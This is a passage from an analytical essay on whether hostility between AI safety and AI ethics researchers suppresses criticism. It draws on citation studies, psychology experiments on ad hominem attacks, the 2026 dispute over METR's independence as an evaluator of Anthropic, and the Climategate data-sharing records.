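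| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.19% | 2.14% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.48% | 0.34% |

Compartmentalized coexistence papers present both fields' concerns side by side but avoid the disagreements. Critical bridging papers set out the disagreements while looking for common ground, and radical confrontation papers try to discredit the other side. Overall, 95.4% of papers were disengaged, meaning silent about the other side, and these were about 100 times as common as confrontational papers.

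Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational, which fits Häggström's impression that demands for silence came mostly from the ethics side. But this difference comes from only 26 ethics papers and 6 safety papers. Counting both confrontational and bridging papers, 47 ethics papers and 44 safety papers discussed the other field seriously. The two camps therefore addressed each other about equally often, but differed in how often they rejected the other's approach or tried to combine it with their own.

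The scoring has some weaknesses. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves, including all 172 that the model had first placed in one of the three rarer modes. Their agreement with the model was mediocre, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect). They then read the model's reasons wherever the scores differed and changed their own scores when the reasons convinced them. This raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62, but the higher figures aren't independent evidence that the model was right, because its reasons had influenced their scores.

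They also checked only 100 of the papers that the model had classified as disengaged. With a sample that small, they could have missed a 2% error rate, which would mean that about 67 more papers belonged in the rarer modes. That would matter a good deal to anyone studying those modes, but more than 93% of papers would still be disengaged.

The names of the modes can mislead, too. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but the scores can't show whether an omission is deliberate. A paper about robots that explore unsafe places has no reason to discuss hiring discrimination. A polite, well-argued rejection of the other field's position would count as radical confrontation. One of their examples of that mode is an argument that fears of losing control of AI presume abilities that deployed systems often lack, which is disagreement,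 not hostility, by the definition used here. Yet a paper with one sneering sentence about the other field would count as disengagement if the rest of it were unrelated to that field.

A better estimate of the amount of criticism may therefore be the 91 papers with high engagement, or 2.6% of the total. Even these contained little outright opposition. A second model, GPT-6.1 Sol, recorded the stance that papers in the three rarer modes took toward each risk or remedy they discussed. Of the 1,254 stances it found, 71% were endorsements, 26% were conditional endorsements, and only 1.4%, or about 17, contested the risk or remedy. Nobody checked this coding against independent human judgment, so the exact number deserves little weight.

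None of the 91 papers in these exchanges addressed methods for making models robust against attack or error, compared with 20% of disengaged papers. They were much more likely than disengaged papers to discuss moral reasoning and how to train models on human preferences. The camps thus tend to engage each other on questions about values, and seldom on engineering claims that a test could settle. In each field, about three-quarters of the papers in the rarer modes questioned whether safety tests measure what their designers intend. But this theme was most common in compartmentalized coexistence, so the two fields often make the same criticism without directing it at each other.

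This doesn't mean that 95% of errors go uncorrected, because most papers contain nothing that the other camp is equipped to check, and one good critical paper can correct a claim that hundreds of others repeat. Neither team measured how many doubtful claims received an outside check, which is what we would most like to know. Their results do show that a theory about hostile papers applies to very little of the published record. If hostility does much damage there, it's probably by discouraging people from writing criticism.

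### A comparison with the dispute over salt

Nutrition researchers have argued for decades about whether everyone should eat less salt. Supporters say eating less would lower blood pressure and so prevent many heart attacks and strokes, while opponents say very low intake has harms of its own. *Why do we think we know what we know?* (Trinquart, Johns and Galea, 2016) classified 269 reports on the question from 1978 to 2014 as supporting salt reduction (54%), contradicting the case for it (33%) or inconclusive (13%).

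Trinquart and colleagues then traced 2,156 citations among the reports. After adjusting for the type of report, its age and the prominence of its journal, they found that the odds of a citation were 1.51 times as high when two reports agreed. For instance, a report with a 15% chance of citing an opponent's work would have about a 21% chance of citing similar work from its own side. They describe the result as two silos without a genuine scientific conversation. That seems a little strong for an odds ratio of 1.51, since the two sides still cited each other fairly often. They also note that citing a report doesn't mean endorsing it, so some of the citations between the sides may have been criticism.

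The division was clearer in the systematic reviews, which are supposed to gather all the good evidence on a question. A study included in one review had only a 27% chance of being included in another. Studies that supported salt reduction had a 44% chance of appearing in a review that reached the same conclusion and a 23% chance of appearing in other reviews. The choice of studies also affects what a review concludes, so this doesn't prove bias. But someone who read only one side's reviews would have seen different evidence from someone who read only the other side's.

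AI research doesn't look unusual beside this. Trinquart and colleagues also measured co-authorship, and their index implies that about 83.5% of links joined people with the same position, almost exactly Roytburg and Miller's figure. Both figures are too high because co-authors share the papers that determine their labels. But the salt researchers were all writing about one question, so differences in topic can't explain their separation as easily as they can in AI.

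AI researchers may mention each other less than the salt researchers did. According to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never refer to the other field. However, a fair comparison would need a set of AI papers that all address one disputed claim, as the salt reports did.

Two commentaries on the salt study show that silence and attack can occur in the same dispute. Neal (2016), who chaired the Australian branch of a group that campaigns against salt, wrote that the evidence "raises important questions about the reasoning skills of the non-believers". Ioannidis (2016) described how believers in other medical claims reacted after large trials refuted those claims. Supporters of beta-carotene kept citing the original claim as if the trials had never happened, while supporters of vitamin E for preventing heart disease attacked the trials and found "a zillion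 problems with them". Attacking the trials is probably better for correcting errors than ignoring them, because other researchers can check whether the alleged problems are real.

### Accelerationists, skeptics and social media

Both AI studies leave out accelerationists and most skeptics, who seldom publish at these conferences. They also leave out social media and forums, where much of the argument happens. Axios' *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat* (2026) notes that AI researchers were influential on the platform long before Musk bought it. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Adam Gleave, founder of the research organization FAR.AI, says that by the time a conference takes place, people have usually seen its big papers on Twitter.

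There is little research on these places. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) calls the large-scale study of AI discourse "relatively small", and existing studies measure opinions more often than exchanges. *AI discourse analyzed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used a language model to summarize the views of about 740 influential X accounts from 400,000 posts. The accounts fell into five clusters. Two were worried about catastrophe, one wanted to build more powerful AI through relentless scaling, one wanted open models, and one doubted that current methods would lead to human-level AI. The last cluster also wanted more attention to present harms, so the skeptic and ethics camps looked like a single group. The post is useful for seeing who holds which views, but it doesn't count how often one cluster answers or insults another.

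*Why They Disagree* (2025) also covers people other than safety and ethics researchers. It pairs optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and identifies where they differ. For example, it compares the arguments of Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio, who agree that AI will eliminate jobs. On existential risk alone, the method produced 9,182 pairs of arguments by different speakers. But the study paired the arguments afterward, and the speakers may never have replied to each other.

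The best count of attacks between the camps covers posts by members of the public. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label posts in 25 Reddit communities as toxic if they were rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. In the 21 communities devoted to supporting, opposing or debating AI, 30.0% of posts were toxic, compared with 4.4% in four general AI communities. In the pro-AI communities, 67.2% of toxic posts attacked people who oppose AI, and in the anti-AI communities, 46.5% attacked people who support or use it.

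These numbers are far higher than anything in the research papers, but they describe different people. Zhang and colleagues chose communities because they were devoted to the conflict, and many are about AI art. The toxicity figures also cover only posts, not the comments, where people reply to each other. Hostility over AI can be common in one place and rare in another, even on the same website, so a researcher's papers could be a poor guide to how the same researcher behaves online.

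### Does hostility elsewhere cause the silence?

There was ill will outside the papers. In a November 2022 talk that Häggström quotes, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said the two communities "despise each other". Someone who expects contempt from the other camp might well avoid its conferences and avoid criticizing its claims. A harsh tone can also change how readers judge criticism, but this section is about why there is so little of it.

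Other explanations don't require hostility. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) examines how the safety community produces and spreads its ideas through web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. A student can discover the field on a forum, get career advice from its members, read their papers there and then join an AI company, all within one community. The paper dates the growth of this community to the early 2000s, long before the public quarrels of 2023. Its members therefore already had their own places to publish and argue, and didn't need a fight with ethics researchers to make them use those places.

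Transformer reports practical reasons for staying in those places. Even fast conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which feels very slow to people who expect transformative AI within a few years. Many safety researchers also share funders, offices and friends in London or the San Francisco Bay Area. In 2023, the AI professor David Krueger listed the reasons safety researchers outside universities had given him for not publishing at mainstream conferences. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write such papers, and were too busy. None mentioned hostility, though people may be reluctant to admit they are avoiding someone.

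Distrust may still have contributed to the original separation. Krueger said that until recently most academics dismissed the field as "very fringe", and the interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra compared their suspicion to what people feel toward someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". This distrust came from academic computer scientists in general, not specifically from the ethics camp.

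Some criticism also appears in places where the two studies didn't look. Ahmed and colleagues discuss critiques of the safety community at length, in a journal that neither team searched. Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* reports that the editors of that journal issue argued that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what authors can say in mainstream computer science publications. Whether or not that is true, critics who believe it will publish elsewhere. The camps may therefore criticize each other more than the two studies found, but in places where the other camp is unlikely to see it.

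In the data, ethics papers are more confrontational than safety papers and less likely to mention the other field, which fits the idea that hostility causes silence. But safety papers may mention ethics more often simply because introductions now routinely list bias and fairness. On current evidence, differences in subject and habit seem enough to explain most of the silence. Hostility is a more plausible cause on subjects that both camps study, such as benchmarks and explanations of how models work, because there they have a reason to answer each other and mostly don't.

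Better evidence is possible because both teams have published their data. If hostility causes silence, serious discussion between the fields should have declined after the 2023 quarrel over the pause letter, and declined more than discussion between neighboring specialties that had no quarrel. Researchers whom the other camp had personally attacked should also have been more likely to stop citing that camp than similar colleagues who were not attacked. If both groups of researchers cite the other camp equally rarely, and did so before 2023, making the debate friendlier would probably do less to correct errors than giving the camps a reason to read each other's work.

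## How hostility changes the way criticism is made and judged

Safety and ethics researchers mostly ignore each other in their papers, but since September 2026 people from several camps have argued over whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, is independent of Anthropic, which outsiders can partly check. METR's critics have pointed to real conflicts of interest and also made accusations they couldn't support, sometimes in the same paragraph. Experiments in other fields suggest how mixing valid criticism with unsupported accusations affects readers, the people under attack and anyone who might otherwise have joined the debate.

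### Attacks on motives

*The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims promoted by scientists* (Barnes et al., 2018) tested how 439 college students and 199 other adults judged scientific claims that came with an attack on the evidence, an attack on the scientist, or both. Attacks on the scientist lowered readers' attitudes toward the claims about as much as attacks on the evidence did, and an alleged conflict of interest lowered them about as much as alleged fraud.

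A critic can look up an evaluator's donors in an afternoon, while repeating one of its tests can take weeks and requires access to the model. If criticizing the donors persuades readers just as well, a critic who mainly wants to win has little reason to repeat the test, though that is how errors in it would be found.

The readers in this study were not experts, and they had only a short text to go on. Doctors are better at judging the evidence, but a trial's funder still influences them. For *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Kesselheim and colleagues sent 503 internists summaries of trials of three invented drugs and got 269 replies. They randomly varied how rigorous each trial was and whether the summary listed the funder as a drug company, listed it as the US National Institutes of Health, or didn't mention one. The doctors could tell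 rigorous trials from sloppy ones and were more willing to prescribe drugs tested in the rigorous ones. But the odds that they would prescribe a drug were about half as high when the summary listed company funding as when it listed government funding. This difference was about the same for rigorous and sloppy trials.

Harsh language also damages the credibility of the person who uses it. König and Jucks (2019), in *Hot topics in science communication*, showed people a scientific debate in which one speaker was either neutral or aggressive, and was introduced as either a scientist or a lobbyist. Viewers trusted the lobbyist less than the scientist but found his information just as credible. When the speaker was aggressive, they trusted him less, found his information less credible and felt that they had learned less from the debate. A critic can therefore make a sound point less credible by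 stating it aggressively. Psychologists argued over this trade-off during their own field's crisis.

### Judging a point by who makes it

People who are criticized also consider who is criticizing them. In *"It's OK if we say it, but you can't"*, Hornsey, Oppes and Svensson (2002) had Australians read criticisms of Australia attributed to either an Australian or a foreigner. The same words caused more offense when attributed to the foreigner, apparently because readers assumed that a fellow Australian meant well. In *Shooting the messenger*, Esposo, Hornsey and Spoor (2013) found that people rejected outside critics whether their arguments were strong or weak.

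This suggests that better arguments alone may not persuade people in another AI camp. But a recount of test transcripts has an agreed answer, unlike criticism of a country, and Mercier and Sperber's work on reasoning suggests that people find it harder to dismiss an objection when they can see for themselves that it is right.

Expert reviewers show a similar bias. In *Publication prejudices* (1977), Michael Mahoney sent 75 journal reviewers versions of a manuscript with identical methods but results that either supported or contradicted the reviewers' own theoretical views. Reviewers rated the methods lower when the results contradicted their views. The manuscript also contained a small accidental inconsistency, which about 70% of these reviewers noticed, compared with only about a quarter of those whose views were supported. The groups were small, so the exact figures mean little, but the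 pattern is consistent with opponents judging work less fairly while catching more of its errors.

Reviewers can also be biased against work from outside their own network, even when they don't dislike the researchers. Teplitskiy and colleagues (2018), in *The sociology of scientific validity*, studied reviews of 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts at PLOS ONE, a journal that tells reviewers to judge only whether the science is valid. Reviewers' scores rose by about 0.11 on a scale from 1 to 4 for each co-authorship step closer they were to the authors. Favoritism among friends can't fully explain this, because very distant reviewers also gave lower scores than distant ones, and neither group had much to gain from being kind. Teplitskiy and colleagues think the main cause is that researchers in different networks disagree about what good science looks like. Excluding only the authors' friends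 as reviewers would leave most of the effect of that disagreement in place.

The result doesn't apply directly to AI. In Roytburg and Miller's network, ethics authors were slightly closer to safety authors than to each other, so a penalty based on distance alone would affect ethics authors' own colleagues about as much as the safety camp.

### Silence among allies

A camp's own members are often best placed to point out its mistakes, since they know the work and their side will listen to them. Hostility could discourage them from doing so, because they may fear punishment from their own side or may not want to give the opposing camp criticism it can use.

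The best survey evidence concerns fear of punishment. For *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*, Clark and colleagues (2024) interviewed 41 professors and then surveyed 470 about ten conclusions that many psychologists consider taboo. For each conclusion, some professors were completely certain it was true and others were completely certain it was false. Those more confident that the conclusions were true reported more self-censorship, so psychologists' public statements would have been a misleading guide to the balance of opinion. Nearly all the professors worried about social sanctions for stating their views, and tenured professors were no less afraid.

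These are self-reports, and most of the professors opposed punishing colleagues for their conclusions, so some may have overestimated the danger, though an overestimate would silence people just as well. The survey provides no evidence about the second motive, reluctance to help an opponent, which is the one a feud between camps would strengthen. To study it in AI, researchers could ask members of each camp whether they have ever kept quiet about an error by their own side, and why.

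Deference can also silence critics, even without hostility. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied what happened to research areas in the life sciences after a leading figure died early. That person's collaborators published less in the area, while outsiders published more, and the outsiders' papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. The outsiders had apparently held back while the leading figure was alive. The AI camps have leading figures too, and not all reluctance to contradict them comes from fear of the other side.

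### Who leaves

Abuse drives some people out of public arguments. *'I hope you die'* (Nogrady, 2021) reports a *Nature* survey of 321 scientists who had spoken to the media about COVID-19. Fifteen percent had received death threats. Those attacked most often were also the most likely to say the experience had greatly affected their willingness to speak to the media again. People with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer the survey, so the percentage can't be taken as typical.

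Wikipedia, where editors routinely correct each other's errors, provides a larger sample. In *Toxic comments are associated with reduced activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia* (2023), Smirnov, Oprea and Strohmaier examined 57 million comments on the discussion pages of 8.5 million editors. After receiving a toxic comment, editors lost the equivalent of 0.5 to 2 active days in the short term and were more likely to leave Wikipedia. The study was observational, so the quarrel that led to the comment might also have made the editor want to quit.

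In a field experiment, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues (2025, *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*) used a browser extension to hide toxic posts at random for six weeks on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. People who saw less toxicity spent less time on the sites, and what they wrote became less toxic. So hostility attracts an audience and spreads, even though it drives away some of its targets.

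None of these studies examined whether the people who left were more moderate than those who stayed. It is reasonable to guess that they were, because someone who agrees with neither side has fewer defenders. If so, the AI debate would lose the "surprising validators" that Bristow and colleagues want more of.

### How the METR dispute began

METR has worked with Anthropic for years. People have questioned its independence since at least December 2023, when it became a separate nonprofit, and METR itself described its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots rather than audits. The question became urgent in September 2026, when Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that every frontier AI company give a team of outside evaluators, "such as METR", the kind of access employees have, to verify that the company was keeping its safety commitments. He wrote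 that Anthropic would start at once, and cited as a precedent the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

The essay appeared around the time of Coxon's resignation, and Johnston thinks it probably explains why METR became a target of the backlash that followed. On 14 September, Kevin Bass (2026) said on X that he had audited Anthropic's finances and wanted Congress to investigate. He wrote that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll" and belonged to a self-financing machine for spreading doom. Two days later, the newsletter writer SE Gyges published *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), a longer and better-argued piece that concluded it was not.

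Some of the people who would choose evaluators shared this criticism. According to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), some White House officials and AI executives considered existing safety testers too close to the leading companies.

### Money

METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't accept donations that come from employees of frontier AI companies or are made at their direction. It does accept what it calls "significant free tokens", which are credits for running the companies' models. Gyges argues that turning down cash while taking tokens doesn't make METR independent, because tokens are the companies' main product and worth millions of dollars. This is a fair point, since METR couldn't easily do its work without the tokens and the companies decide whether to provide them.

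The other financial tie is through donors. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is one of the largest funders of AI safety work, and its main backers invested in Anthropic. It funded the Alignment Research Center, from which METR split off. Gyges also reports that METR received $10 million from a program at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that everyone understood where the money would end up but admits having no proof.

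Bass puts the value of the Anthropic stock in Moskovitz's foundation at $500 million in early 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later. If these figures are right, they show that some of the money in AI safety grows when Anthropic does well, but not that METR depends on that money. METR names many supporters, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK government's AI Security Institute, but not Moskovitz's foundation. The list is incomplete, since it also leaves out RAND. It does include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor has been Tallinn, another early Anthropic investor. METR's *Updates* page says that it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could probably survive the loss of a $10 million grant. Only a full list of donors and amounts would show whether it could survive losing every donor who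 holds Anthropic stock.

### Friends, spouses and former colleagues

METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks this understates the problem. Holden Karnofsky, a former head of Coefficient Giving whom METR thanked in some of its early work, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Accounting rules would disqualify an auditor who had lived with or dated the people being audited, and Gyges believes METR's staff would probably fail such a test. Gyges doesn't document this claim about particular people, but METR could settle it. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts in public.

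Curi adds two cases. One of the lead investigators in METR's inquiry into an AI incident involving OpenAI and the software company Hugging Face is married to the researcher Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson responded that Christiano joined after the inquiry had ended. In the second case, an Anthropic employee had recently left to work at METR. People in the field defend such moves by saying that the research community is small and that former employees know best how to test the models. These reasons explain why the ties exist, but the ties could still do harm.

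### Who controls the report

The most important tie between METR and Anthropic may be Anthropic's power over what METR sees and publishes, because that power doesn't depend on their staff knowing each other. When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR published their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they stated that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the text. Anthropic removed nothing. They made small changes in response to its comments but kept all their conclusions.

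Two weeks later, METR had better terms for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but the public saw less of the evidence. Anthropic could remove only nonpublic information, and METR could say that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on what was missing. METR freely shared its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. METR had far more access than in the earlier review, which drew only on a written report, so there was more confidential information to remove.

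An evaluator might also soften a report to keep its access, and no record of deletions would show that. Gyges makes this argument about METR, whose staff know that Anthropic can ask them to leave, which a bank can't do to its supervisors.

### Has METR gone easy on Anthropic?

METR's published reviews don't appear to be favors to Anthropic. In May 2026, months before the dispute, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the company's argument that the risk of its models automating research was very low. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models in use in July had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed a threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

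*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also disclosed that, in the private version of the report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher, which the public version had played down. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better.

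Bass could explain a reassuring verdict from METR as protecting Anthropic's value, and an alarming one as advertising how powerful Anthropic's models are. Because the theory fits any verdict, METR's verdicts alone can't test it. One way to test it would be to give the same evidence to evaluators without ties to Anthropic or its investors and compare their conclusions with METR's.

### Careful critics and the political campaign

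The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman came closest to making the charge testable. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), he mapped the links among AI companies, their investors, the investors' charities and the twelve member organizations of the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside testers. He used a lot of help from AI to build the map and asked readers to report mistakes. He also judged METR by its own rule, under which a conflict of interest matters if a reasonable outsider who knew about all the conflicts would trust an assessment materially less. He says he is concerned with the structure and not with individuals' intentions.

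Gyges's essay is harder to classify because it is both serious criticism and hostile, by the definition used here. Gyges praises METR's professionalism and candor, cites sources for most of the essay's facts and says which suspicion lacks proof. Gyges also says that Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors amounts to a "malicious lie" and that METR is complicit because it didn't correct it. The comparison does fail in an important way, since bank supervisors have legal powers and METR has none. But calling it a lie requires knowing what Amodei believed, and Gyges concedes elsewhere that Amodei might have sincerely believed it or just explained the idea badly.

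Bass also starts with a checkable fact, the growth of an investment, but then treats it as proof of what METR's staff want and what they will conclude. The accounts Johnston studied, including that of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, strayed further from METR's work and mixed attacks on it with claims that AI safety was a project of the "woke left". Readers who saw the conflict-of-interest argument only alongside such claims would have had little reason to take it seriously unless they already disliked AI safety.

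Johnston is an advocate too. He runs the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns for AI companies to behave more responsibly, and he sympathizes with the people under attack. He concedes that well-funded groups are promoting concern about AI and that they deserve skepticism. His main point is that METR's attackers have interests of their own, which is true but has no bearing on whether METR is independent. Readers who dismissed Gyges because Andreessen Horowitz was saying similar things would be making the mistake that Esposo and colleagues observed in their experiment.

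People on more than one political side raised the question. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, published on the legal site Just Security, Aswad (2026) asked whether Anthropic's approach would lead to meaningful oversight.

### What METR, Anthropic and the AI Evaluator Forum changed

On 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (AI Evaluator Forum, 2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories. Its first condition is that evaluators be independent. They should control their own reports and disclose and reduce conflicts of interest. No frontier AI company should own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or reward them for particular findings. The letter also asks companies to use several evaluators and to let them say where they disagree.

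On the same day, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside the company. This might have answered the complaint about a close-knit safety community, but Accenture was already the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Accenture therefore seems to fail the Forum's condition about other business, which METR meets. Anthropic would also pay for the evaluation, though it said that pooled or government money would be better if it existed. It isn't obvious whether METR's mostly social conflicts of interest or Accenture's mostly commercial ones would distort a report more.

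Anthropic set out its own criteria in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026). Evaluators should be expert, hold no equity in the company they evaluate, and not depend on it financially or operationally. Besides METR and Accenture, Anthropic named SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, as an evaluator and said it was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

METR's most thoughtful answer came from Ajeya Cotra, a member of its technical staff writing in a personal capacity. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argued that it was premature to talk of evaluators "auditing" and "verifying" AI companies, because the companies' safety claims were too vague to check. Cotra wanted evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that outside scientists can reach their own conclusions and spot evaluators who are too friendly to the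 companies. Cotra did not mention Gyges, but thus publicly qualified the bank comparison nine days after Gyges complained that METR had failed to do so. The deletions in November showed how much this remedy depends on what a company agrees to release.

It is hard to say which of these changes the critics caused. Amodei had promised the deeper access before most of the criticism appeared. The Forum's detailed standard, AEF-1, came even earlier, in December 2025, according to the *Governance* page of Transluce, the research organization that founded and chairs the Forum.

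One exchange did work as error correction should. After Bak-Coleman's November post, people involved with the Forum sent him the AEF-1 standard. He read all 19 pages and published specific objections in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026). The standard covers jobs that evaluation staff hold at the company during the evaluation, but not past or upcoming ones. In METR's November assessment, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet the answer on the checklist was "No". PNAS, a leading journal, asks its authors about the previous four years.

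Bak-Coleman learned about the job talks from METR's own disclosures, though the form didn't require METR to report the conflict. A rule that relies on evaluators to disclose more than it requires is weak, but this one would be easy to fix. Other gaps will be harder to fix. Donors can hold stakes in AI companies without disclosing them, and nothing in the standard stops a company from using future access as leverage. AEF-1 also bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator but doesn't bar the company's competitors from doing so. Goodfire, which Anthropic invested in, became an evaluator of OpenAI in November.

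He was blunt, calling the standard "Swiss cheese" and illustrating it with a story about rag dolls. But he quoted the clauses he objected to and showed how other fields had solved the same problems, so the Forum can fix its standard whatever it thinks of him.

### When motives are worth attacking

Critics sometimes have good reason to mention money. In a review for the medical research network Cochrane, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), Lundh and colleagues combined 75 studies that compared company-funded research on drugs and medical devices with other research. Company-funded studies were 1.34 times as likely to reach favorable conclusions, and the usual checks on research quality did not explain the difference. A reader who looked only at each study's methods would therefore have missed a bias they could have caught by asking the cruder question of who paid.

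So the doctors in Kesselheim's experiment may have been right to discount even rigorous company trials, although the experiment doesn't show whether they discounted them by the right amount. The parallel with METR is loose, because drug companies often pay for their trials and help design them, whereas METR takes no fee and the suspected influence comes through donors, friendships and access. No one has measured how much bias such ties produce.

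Politeness can also keep problems from getting attention. In a small field where people share offices, funders and sometimes homes, those who know the most about a conflict of interest have the most to lose by describing it bluntly. People had questioned METR's independence for nearly three years before September 2026, but it became a public issue only when the criticism was much less polite and the stakes were much higher.

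Ideology can bias a field even when no one is paid. Gebru and Torres (2024) make the best-known argument of this kind in *The TESCREAL bundle*. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, which they treat as one family of beliefs about transforming humanity through technology. They argue that these beliefs are why so many companies take it for granted that they should build artificial general intelligence, a system that can do almost anything. They trace the beliefs to the eugenics movement of the twentieth century and argue that eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes remain widespread among people trying to build such systems. They also argue that talk of "safety" helps these people avoid accountability.

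Members of the movements also responded with some anger. Hughes and Sennesh (2023), in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, had already compared the TESCREAL idea to a conspiracy theory and complained that it ignored the movements' left-wing traditions. Brennan (2024), in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, objected that the label lumps together people who want very different things.

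The replies are strongest against the claim about attitudes. Quotations from prominent members can show that some people in a movement hold ugly views, but not how common those views are. Measuring that would take a survey of AI researchers, with engineers in other fields for comparison. Nor do a belief's disreputable origins make it false. History is more useful for explaining why a group doesn't question something. For example, few people inside a company whose stated purpose is to build general intelligence will ask whether anyone should build it. Longino wanted critics from outside for this reason.

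Gebru and Torres also make an argument that doesn't depend on their historical claims. They say engineers can test a system for safety when it has a defined task, because they know what it should do and under what conditions. Nobody can do this for a system that is supposed to do everything, so they think developers should build systems with defined tasks instead. A safety researcher who stopped reading at the word "eugenics" would miss this argument, even though much of it might be familiar. Cotra, who works at an organization that critics call a tool of the doomers, also says there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. All three agree that the tests companies would need don't yet exist, although Cotra wants evaluators to develop the science while Gebru and Torres want companies to stop building systems without defined tasks.

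## Whether hostility makes researchers withhold data

The agents in O'Connor and Weatherall's model publish every result they get, so distrust can only change how they read the evidence. In real disputes, distrust might also make researchers withhold evidence. A researcher who expects opponents to use her data against her may share less of it. The opponents then take her refusal as a sign that she is hiding something, and they ask again, more often and less politely. That confirms her opinion of them, so she refuses again. If this happens often, hostility blocks correction at the third step, when someone has made a good criticism and needs data to check it.

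Two British disputes left unusually good records of such a spiral because the researchers' universities are subject to freedom-of-information law, which requires them to release what they hold on request unless an exemption applies. The Information Commissioner's Office enforces the law, and either side can appeal its decisions to a tribunal.

### Temperature records at the Climatic Research Unit

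The Climatic Research Unit (CRU) at the University of East Anglia compiles a record of land temperatures from weather stations around the world. In February 2005 its director, Phil Jones, refused to give the station data to Warwick Hughes, an Australian critic, asking why he should share them when "your aim is to try and find something wrong with it". In another email that month he told a colleague that if two other critics learned Britain now had a freedom-of-information law, he would sooner delete the file than send it to anyone.

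The researcher's own words show the first stage of the spiral. The reason for refusing is odd, because trying to find something wrong with a result is what Merton meant by organized skepticism.

One of those other critics was Stephen McIntyre, a Canadian who ran the blog Climate Audit. In July 2009 the university refused to give him station data that it had already given to another academic, saying that agreements with national weather services forbade it to share the data. McIntyre asked his readers to each request the agreements for a few countries, and the university received about 60 requests within days. That November someone copied more than 1,000 emails from the university's server and put them online. Critics took the emails as proof that climate scientists had been hiding something.

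The university commissioned an inquiry led by Muir Russell, a former civil servant, which reported in July 2010. The Associated Press (2010) reported that Russell had no doubts about the scientists' honesty or the rigor of their work but found a consistent failure to be properly open. According to Times Higher Education's *Opacity of UEA's actions contributed to Climategate scandal, says Russell report* (2010), the inquiry concluded that CRU had been "unhelpful and defensive" toward reasonable requests and had helped create the conditions for the campaign against it. Russell thus held the researchers partly responsible for the hostility, though the 2005 emails show that they already expected an attack.

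The inquiry also found that the secrecy had protected very little. According to The Independent, the raw data that skeptics kept asking for were available from other sources, and a competent person could work out the computer code independently. Russell's team did so for a trial analysis, and the Independent Climate Change Email Review (2010) later published its own code for others to run.

This didn't satisfy the critics. In *Climategate Inquiries*, Andrew Montford argued that this inquiry and two others were hurried and insufficiently independent, and that the Royal Society had let CRU suggest which of its papers one panel should examine. The last complaint is serious because that panel was supposed to judge CRU's science. But it doesn't affect the temperature analysis, which anyone could repeat without trusting the panel.

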